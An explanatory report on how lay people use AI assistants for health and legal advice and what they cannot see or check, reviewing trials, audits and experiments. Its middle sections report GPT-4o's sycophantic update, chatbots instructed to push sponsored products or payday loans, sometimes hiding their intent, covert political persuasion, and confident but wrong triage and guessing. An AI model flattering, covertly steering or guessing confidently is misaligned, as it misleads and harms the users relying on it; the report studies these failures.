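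### Newer models

Participants in the Oxford trial used three models, all from 2024, between August and October of that year. Those models are now far behind the leading assistants, so 34.5% is not a good estimate of the success rate for people using current ones. Better models should make fewer plain mistakes and may be better at asking for what the user has left out. It is less clear that they will help people choose among several suggestions, though a model that offered one well-explained answer instead of a list might.

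*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested the value of having a chatbot ask users questions. The researchers recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that doctors learn for taking a history, and two let the model choose its own.

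The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version led by the user. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one the person later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the version where doctors had chosen the questions (77.5%) and the one where the model had (72.1%). Clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the model, although they could not ask the patient anything further.

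This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover many of the facts lay users leave out. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, newer than those in the Oxford trial but well behind today's. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not the user's decision. Someone with the right diagnosis fourth on a list of five may still stay at home when they should go to hospital. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about people who never saw a clinician.

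A smaller study tested a chatbot in a real clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The results are encouraging, but Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The patients also had a doctor watching, which people at home lack.

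The closest counterpart to the Oxford trial is a much larger one in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. It compared people using an AI model (DeepSeek, according to the listing on Syfrah) with people using an ordinary internet search. It also measured each person's first guess without help. The Oxford trial had no group without help, so it could not show whether an assistant is better than guessing, the realistic alternative for some people.

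Patients report benefits that a test of diagnosis would miss. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks about how they used language models during their care. The patients used them to understand medical jargon, to communicate better with their doctors and for company when they were worried. The group was small, the benefits were self-reported, and the researchers had told everyone at the start that the tools do not replace professional care. Still, both of the losses in the Oxford trial should be smaller when an assistant explains a hospital letter than when it helps someone decide whether to call an ambulance, because the assistant has the letter's full text and the patient will often see a doctor afterwards.

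### Legal questions

A lay user with a legal problem also has to decide which facts to mention. A tenant might write that her landlord is throwing her out and ask whether he can. The answer may depend on the date on the notice, the kind of tenancy and where she lives. If she leaves these out, her question is underspecified, meaning it lacks facts needed for a correct answer. A lawyer would ask for them in the first few minutes.

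Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the standard tests of legal AI skip the work of preparing the facts. Someone with legal training has typically already selected the relevant facts, put them in a sensible order and made the stage of the case clear. The scores are therefore closer to the best a model can do than to how it will perform for someone without a lawyer. In American state courts, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

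Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers write differently from lawyers, and that language models do worse with this kind of writing. In a survey of American federal courts, chief judges and clerks described filings by people without lawyers that omitted important information or buried it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know which claims the lawyers had written, rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. Language models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and they often fill a gap with an assumption instead of asking. In a small experiment, Lou and Shin degraded questions from a benchmark based on law school exams in two ways that imitate lay writing, and all three models they tested did worse.

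They also fear that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because those who can already frame a good question will gain most. That is possible, but much of their evidence on how models handle poor input comes from 2023 to 2025, and a model that learns to interview a tenant properly would narrow the gap. Their criticism of the benchmarks doesn't depend on that prediction. A high score on well-framed questions is weak evidence that a model can handle poorly framed ones. The Oxford researchers found something similar in medicine, where the models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models.

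For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for a real legal matter of their own. The posts ran from January 2023 to January 2026, and nine in ten involved ChatGPT. In 17.3% of the posts, the writer reported checking the advice independently, against an official source, with a professional or by asking another model. In 30 posts (19.6%), the writer asked other Reddit users about the advice while there was still time to change course, but most posts mentioned neither step.

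Fifteen of the writers checked answers by comparing several models, one by making them "argue with each other". This may expose an invented court case, but models can also share a mistake. The usefulness of asking Reddit depends heavily on the forum. Posts in the legal forums drew an average of 2.5 comments, and about two-thirds of the comments from people there discussed the substance of the legal problem. Posts in the technology forums drew an average of 38.4 comments, about one in nine of which discussed the substance. A post in a technology forum may still attract more useful comments in total, but the writer has to find them among many unhelpful ones.

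The figures are uncertain because people do not describe everything they do in a post. A writer who looked up the statute but did not mention it would count as not having checked, so 17.3% is a minimum for this group. People who write about their legal disputes online are also not typical of everyone who has one. Self-reporting affects the outcomes too. Far more writers reported a good result than a bad one, but someone who won has a better story to tell, and someone who missed a deadline because of bad advice may not know that the advice was to blame.

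Some of the successes did not depend on the advice being right. Several writers found that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving one. This helps a tenant who would otherwise have sent nothing, but the benefit may not last if the other side has a lawyer who can tell whether the letter's claims are sound. Writers reported a good result in half of their disputes with another unrepresented person, but in only about a quarter of those with an individual who had a lawyer. The difference might partly be because the cases involving lawyers were harder.

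A health survey suggests that Reddit's legal posters are not unusual in checking so little. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) found that of 63 people who used chatbots for health information, 12 cross-checked it and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, though with only 63 chatbot users, neither figure is precise.

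### Facts that neither side has

Sometimes a user cannot supply the missing fact because it is what they are asking about. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 73 skin cancer patients, with an average age of 72, who were learning to care for a surgical wound. Each patient practised a 14-step procedure on a mock wound while a voice on a smartwatch gave instructions and answered questions. A researcher secretly operated the voice, which had no view of what the patient was doing.

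Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (41.9%) could not be answered from the written procedure alone. One patient held up an object and asked, "Is this the tape?" Others asked whether a dressing was the right size or whether they had finished a step. A patient who could describe the object well enough for the assistant to identify it might not have needed to ask.

The researchers later put the same questions to seven language models in writing. Given only the conversation so far, the models made at least one error in 68% of their answers on average. With the full procedure and a four-page guide to aftercare, this fell to 55%, and the best model still erred in 39%. Many answers confirmed things the model could not see, such as that the object was the tape. With the full procedure, six of the seven models also more often told a patient about the next step before there was any evidence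 that the current one was complete.

Bali and colleagues also tested six models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with explicit instructions not to do these things. The models still made errors in 47.5% of answers on average.

These error rates combine faults of very different seriousness, from mentioning the next step too early to giving medical guidance that could harm the patient. The patients never used these models themselves, so nobody knows which errors they would have noticed. With a phone camera, an assistant could answer some of the questions, but the patient would give up some privacy. Even without a camera, the medical expert who helped write the reference answers usually found something useful to say. When asked whether a packet was the Vaseline, the expert answered that the Vaseline is in a labelled packet. This lets the patient check for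 herself, which is much safer than relying on a confident yes.

### Professionals also waste good advice

Lack of training does not explain all of this, because doctors with an assistant often do worse than the assistant alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises two randomised trials on diagnosis. In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. In the 2026 trial, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI by itself. Reviews published in 2026 find that AI help improves several measures of diagnosis on average, but with large differences between studies and a substantial risk of bias.

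AI systems can also lead doctors to abandon a right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. The cases weren't real, but if they had been, the patients in those 23 would have been worse off despite the overall improvement.

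Professionals can also choose badly between their own view and a machine's, but they are better protected from the consequences because their unaided judgment is much more accurate. A dermatologist who ignored the AI would still have been right about seven times in ten, whereas participants in the Oxford trial chose the right care less than half the time, with or without an assistant.

Training probably makes more difference to what users tell the model in the first place. Experiments with doctors usually supply a case already written up in medical terms, and a doctor knows which parts of it to type in. Even partial training may be enough to know what to include. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases, and those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4%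 for those without one. Everyone without a model missed the diagnosis for one rare disease. But the students were in about their fourth year of medicine and were unlikely to leave out basic details such as where the pain was.

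## What can users not see or check for themselves?

The parent in the dosing example who uses the pharmacy chain's app sees a text box, a question and a reply. The reply also depends on the chain's instructions to the model, the version of the model running that day and anything the app has stored about the parent, none of which appears on the screen.

### Instructions, updates and memory

A deployer's standing instructions, or system prompt, go to the model with every conversation. They can set a tone, rule out topics or tell the model to prefer certain products. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, most developers keep theirs confidential, and some tell the model to refuse if a user asks to see them. They have decent reasons, since a published prompt can help people get around safety rules and lets competitors copy the company's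 work. Some companies publish theirs anyway, but *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that providers can rewrite these instructions at short notice, often as a quick fix, so a prompt read last week may already be out of date.

Steering is harder to notice when it fits the topic of the conversation. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was easy to notice (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). If an assistant were instructed to favour the pharmacy chain's own fever syrup, its recommendation would not stand out like that in a conversation about a fever.

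Updates can also change an assistant's behaviour without users being told. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

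OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly frankly how this happened. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.) OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably favoured agreeable answers, since someone with a bad plan may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Users' satisfaction therefore contributed to the release of a faulty model.

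OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That should help, but a parent who reads that the model's "personality" has changed still won't know whether its advice on fevers has changed too.

Many assistants also use earlier conversations, and what they have inferred about the user, to personalise their replies. An assistant that has stored yesterday's question about a cold syrup might usefully bring it up today, but the user may not know which stored detail affected an answer. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. People can ask an assistant to summarise the information it has about them, but they can't tell whether the summary is complete. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants who already used AI asked for such summaries when they moved to a new platform.

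### Fifty good answers

Most people judge an assistant by how it has done so far. Suppose one answer in 500 is dangerous. The chance that 50 answers in a row are safe is then (499/500)^50, or about 90%. About nine in ten people who ask 50 questions will therefore get no dangerous answers, and they may honestly tell their friends that the assistant has been reliable.

A person with 50 clean answers does not know the true rate, of course. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, the rule of three: if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. It works like this:

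1. If the rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. Look for the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Any higher rate would make the run even less likely.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

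With 50 clean answers, the limit is 3/50, or 6%, so the person's experience is compatible with one dangerous answer in 17. Lowering the limit to one in 500 would take 1,500 clean answers, or about four years of one question a day.

Even this overstates what a user can learn from personal experience, because it assumes that she recognises a dangerous answer. If she would notice only one in five, 50 answers that all looked fine are compatible with a dangerous-answer rate of almost 30%. The questions also have to be similar, since 50 good recipes are hardly evidence about medicine doses. If the developer changes the model, she may have to start counting again.

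If the 40 million people a day who were asking ChatGPT about health in January had each asked one question, the same rate of one dangerous answer in 500 would have meant 80,000 dangerous answers a day.

Unequal treatment is even harder for one person to detect, because she sees only her own answers. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice to 4% of women and 2% of men with chest pain. A woman who receives a bad answer could ask a male friend to type the same words, but a different answer wouldn't prove unequal treatment, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. She would need about 1,100 answers for each sex to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

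Even researchers with far more data than a single user may be unable to tell whether an assistant treats patients differently by race or sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The patient's race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

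The test did find that advice in borderline cases was much more likely to shift, usually towards less urgent care, when the message included family or friends playing down the symptoms. The odds of a shift were about 12 times as high, although with so few borderline cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 37. Someone who mentions in passing that "my husband thinks it's nothing" can't see the answer she would have received without those words.

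### Confidence and guessing

If a pharmacist hesitates over a dose, a parent has a reason to check the leaflet. An assistant's tone is a much less reliable sign that its answer needs checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, each in a single message with all the facts it needed. The chatbots had to choose one of four levels of urgency, explain their choice and rate their confidence.

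The chatbots under-triaged 23 of the 415 emergencies (5.5%), meaning they advised less urgent care than the case required. They rated their confidence as high in all 23. This doesn't show that they were especially overconfident in the worst cases, because 95.6% of all ratings were high. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that all 23 ratings would be high. The ratings were uninformative because the chatbots chose the wrong level of urgency in almost half of all trials, nearly always one that was too high, and still rated their confidence as high almost every time.

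The chatbots' explanations could also mislead users. In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often described a severe deterioration correctly but then justified waiting 24 to 48 hours, for example by saying that the person had no active suicidal intent. A worried relative might find that reasoning sensible.

It would help if assistants responded "I don't know" when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Most tests of AI models discourage this, because they score a wrong answer no lower than a blank one, and a model that always guesses will sometimes gain points by luck. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, to penalise wrong answers but not refusals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is really a guessing rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong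 answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

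A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The table shows what happens to 100 typical questions from the test, calculated from Artificial Analysis's published scores. The numbers are approximate and may not add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
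| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave by far the most right answers, but it also gave six times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Argon. A pharmacist who can spot the wrong answers might prefer Fable. The parent might be safer with Argon, unless it left so many questions unanswered that they turned to a worse source. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower, especially when an assistant can search the web.

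Nobody can learn these rates by chatting with an assistant, and they change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier edition of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then rose with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers publish their own figures, but users cannot check those either. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the model's stated hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, which may well be true. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%, so it must be measuring something quite different from OpenAI, and a customer who saw both numbers would have trouble reconciling them.

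### Sponsored recommendations

Developers presumably want to fix guessing, but a company may have good commercial reasons to steer its users. Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Several studies this year have tested what happens when sponsorship affects the answer itself, rather than just placing an advert beside it.

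In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more than with the search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61.2% did.

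Only 22.3% of that last group noticed any bias. In another group, the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. This made it less persuasive, and 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% noticed a bias. A "Sponsored" label and a warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as anyone else to keep the book, although some changed their minds once they learned about the steering. So the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can redirect choices without most people noticing, but not that readers ended up with worse books.

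*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which the system prompt mentions a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can offer two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time.

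In a more worrying test, the system prompt instructed the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 of their trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they may include a few replies that warned against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

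When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the sponsored flight fell to 1.0% of recommendations with the open-weight models and to zero with OpenAI's. Asking for a table takes little effort and is worth doing. It works for flights because a traveller can compare prices and departure times once they are side by side. Maier and colleagues do not think price comparison or better-informed users would solve the payday-loan problem, which they would leave to the model's safety training. A table would not help the parent much either if the question is whether the child needs the chain's syrup at all.

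The researchers wrote the instructions in all of these experiments. The results show what a deployer could do, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other consumer assistant sells its recommendations this way. Most system prompts are confidential, however, so users cannot easily rule it out.

### Covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

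Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate had a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A broader measure that combined three questions showed a small, barely detectable effect.

One reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered it. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. People whose earlier chats suggested more such chances later had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the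 fewest, but they were no more persuaded, so passing remarks seem to have little effect.

The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it, but they trusted and used it about as much as the others did. A company that pushed harder would probably be easier to catch, especially for an outsider who compared the assistant's answers over time.

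This is fairly reassuring about the danger that a company could quietly change many people's minds about a policy by adding a line to the system prompt. The researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to shift easily, and they paid people to keep chatting, so the effect might be even smaller in ordinary use. But they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company might. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

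The result is much less reassuring about advice that people ask for. Few users bring up basic income, but someone shopping for a book, a loan or a fever medicine asks for a recommendation, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for the topic to come up. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its intent had only one conversation with each reader, yet the share of sponsored books was still twice what chance would have produced.

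## Who can test an assistant on the user's behalf?

A parent cannot tell whether a pharmacy chain's app often gives the wrong dosing interval, but someone who asked it the same question a few hundred times could. An independent audit is a test of a system by a body that neither built nor sells it. Academics, consumer organisations and broadcasters have published tests of consumer assistants since 2025. Their results vary widely, partly because small choices in how to run a test can change the results.

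### What an audit needs

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to check the app's advice on children's medicines. It would need:

- **The product parents actually use.** Researchers often send questions straight to a model through the developer's programming interface, or API. This skips the chain's system prompt, so it may miss a fault in the app or find one the app doesn't have.
- **Realistic questions.** A parent is more likely to type "she's 15 kilos and burning up, how much can I give her" than a tidy case history. If the app asks about other medicines, the tester should have an answer ready.
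- **Repeated runs.** If the app gives the wrong interval one time in ten, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.
- **A reference answer, fixed in advance.** For the fever medicine, the leaflet supplies one. For many symptoms, doctors have to agree on one, and they may not.
- **New tests after updates.** Some of the questions should stay secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on published ones without improving it elsewhere.

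The number of different cases also matters. Asking an assistant about one syrup 29 times gives good evidence of how it answers questions about that syrup, but hardly any of how it answers questions about other medicines.

### Sixty cases and 960 replies

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch in January 2026. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

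The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgently each of the 60 cases needed care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each case, changing details such as the patient's race or insurance. They used the ordinary web page and started a new conversation each time, so the study does well on access to the real product.

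Half the cases had a single correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the range, where it was right 93% of the time on cases that needed a doctor within weeks. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but never sent them to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 replies about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

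Those 64 replies came from only four cases, covering severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. Including these would have lowered the headline error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

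One of the journal's reviewers made a related objection in the published reports on the Mount Sinai study. Most of the variations barely affected the replies, the reviewer wrote, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

The prompt was also unlike anything a patient would write. According to the study's supplement, the prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

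OpenAI objected to this. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said that it had built the tool for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gives ChatGPT Health about 40 million daily users, but that appears to be OpenAI's figure for health questions across the whole of ChatGPT.)

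The researchers answered that a complete, well-organised case should be easier than the message a worried patient would send. The Oxford trial, in which people left out important symptoms, partly supports this. But an assistant may recover some of the missing facts by asking questions, which the prompt did not allow.

### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney, tested how much the format mattered. The team wrote 17 scenarios of its own with the help of language models. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when they answered natural messages in their own words than when they followed the exam-style instructions. The team also gave each model one asthma case 25 times in each format. Three models recommended emergency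 care in 0 to 24% of attempts when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in 100% when they could write freely. The other two recommended it every time in both formats.

This looked like a strong rebuttal, and an earlier version of the paper presented it as one. Then the team ran the original 60 cases through six models and got a different result:

| Format | Right level of urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
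|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Natural conversation now did slightly worse than the exam format, and the team withdrew its general claim that natural messages fix triage. Error rates on emergencies still varied from 17% to 50% depending on the format. These rates come from the same four emergency cases, without the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had made one mistake on those four messages, so the rates should be compared with 25%, not 52%.

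Much of the increase to 50% seems to come from the scoring. Given the diabetic patient's symptoms without blood tests, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. Two of the six models also served as scorers, which had to reduce each answer to one level of urgency and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, the advice in about 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

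A doctor on the team considered the sampled answers of this kind safe. They may be less safe for a lay user than for a doctor, because a frightened person could more easily make a mistake following a plan with several conditions than following "go now", but nobody tested this. The team also acknowledges that its design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the scorers read it.

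The 52% is therefore not a sound estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not show that it catches them reliably, either. They did not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, and the models they did test were mostly larger than the GPT-5 mini version that Mount Sinai recorded.

The ketoacidosis errors are the most worrying of those that remain. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 5 of 16 replies, even though the prompt included blood tests that established the diagnosis. The six models in the Macquarie study recommended the emergency department for this patient in all 12 attempts with the same prompt, although they were tested on only one of the 16 variations. An exam-style format therefore does not make the error inevitable.

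The asthma case is harder to judge. When the message gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose a level below emergency in 15 of 16 replies, and the other models did so in 8 of 12 with the original prompt. The patient had been wheezing for hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, but could still speak in full sentences. The Mount Sinai study's lead author told NBC News, as quoted by Medical Economics, that anyone with medical training would send the patient in one of the asthma cases to hospital. The doctor who checked answers for the Macquarie team disagreed that the asthma cases had to count as emergencies. If doctors disagree about the reference answer, the score partly measures which doctors the model's answers match.

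Mount Sinai's results on suicidal thoughts don't depend on the choice of letter. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but it did so in 41 of 224 replies. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when no blood tests were included and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. The Macquarie team could not have checked this through an API, because the banner is part of the product, not the model.

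The psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues raises the same questions about format, because it also relied on single messages and fixed levels of urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the most important missing experiment is a scripted conversation, in which testers write the patient's answers in advance and the chatbot can ask for them. Each chatbot could then ask about the inhaler, and all of them would still be tested on the same patient.

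### Asking the same question twice

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), avoided some of these problems. The researchers put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Two-thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries. The researchers used the companies' own websites in July 2026 and let the chatbots answer in prose. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers against standards a panel had set beforehand, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

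| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable, high-risk questions only | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| High-risk questions under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Same advice in both rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The researchers asked the same 150 questions again about ten days later. ChatGPT's advice changed enough to affect what a patient might do for 9 questions, and Grok's did for 23. A few pairs of answers contradicted each other. Two people with the same symptoms could therefore get different advice from the same chatbot, and neither would know. But a chatbot can also give the same bad advice twice, so consistent answers don't prove that the advice is good.

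ChatGPT's 8% is four answers out of 50 high-risk questions, so the true rate for questions like these could be from about 3% to 19%. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately made a third of their questions high-risk, so the overall scores are a poor guide to everyday use. When a chatbot asked for more information, nobody replied. Still, all three chatbots under-triaged some emergencies when they didn't have to choose from lettered options, so exam-style prompts probably don't explain the whole problem.

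The study appeared in November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Four months is quick for a medical journal, but people deciding which chatbot to trust need results sooner.

### Consumer organisations and broadcasters

Consumer organisations can publish faster, and they ask about everyday matters that medical researchers ignore. Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025, and its own experts scored the answers. Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, and Meta AI lowest, at 55% (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*).

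One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit for these tax-free savings accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure. The question is a good test of lay use because a person who has the limit wrong will not think to ask about it.

In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions, and they scored between 60% and 68%. Perplexity was now joint last with ChatGPT, but the questions and some of the scoring criteria had changed, so it may not have got worse. When a chatbot responded to a mortgage question by asking about income and savings, the testers answered. The ChatGPT Health study ruled out this kind of exchange.

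Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the ranking, since a difference of a few points between two tools could easily be chance. But ChatGPT also recommended a savings account that did not exist, and one such answer is enough to show that this can happen. OpenAI said that it got different results when it ran the test with web search on. If that setting makes much difference, testers should report results with and without it, and developers should make the safer option the default.

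Testers can have interests of their own. Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the most reliable three-row SUV and compared their answers with those of AskCR, the AI adviser it offers its members. The organisation knows a great deal about cars, but it was also judging competitors to its own product.

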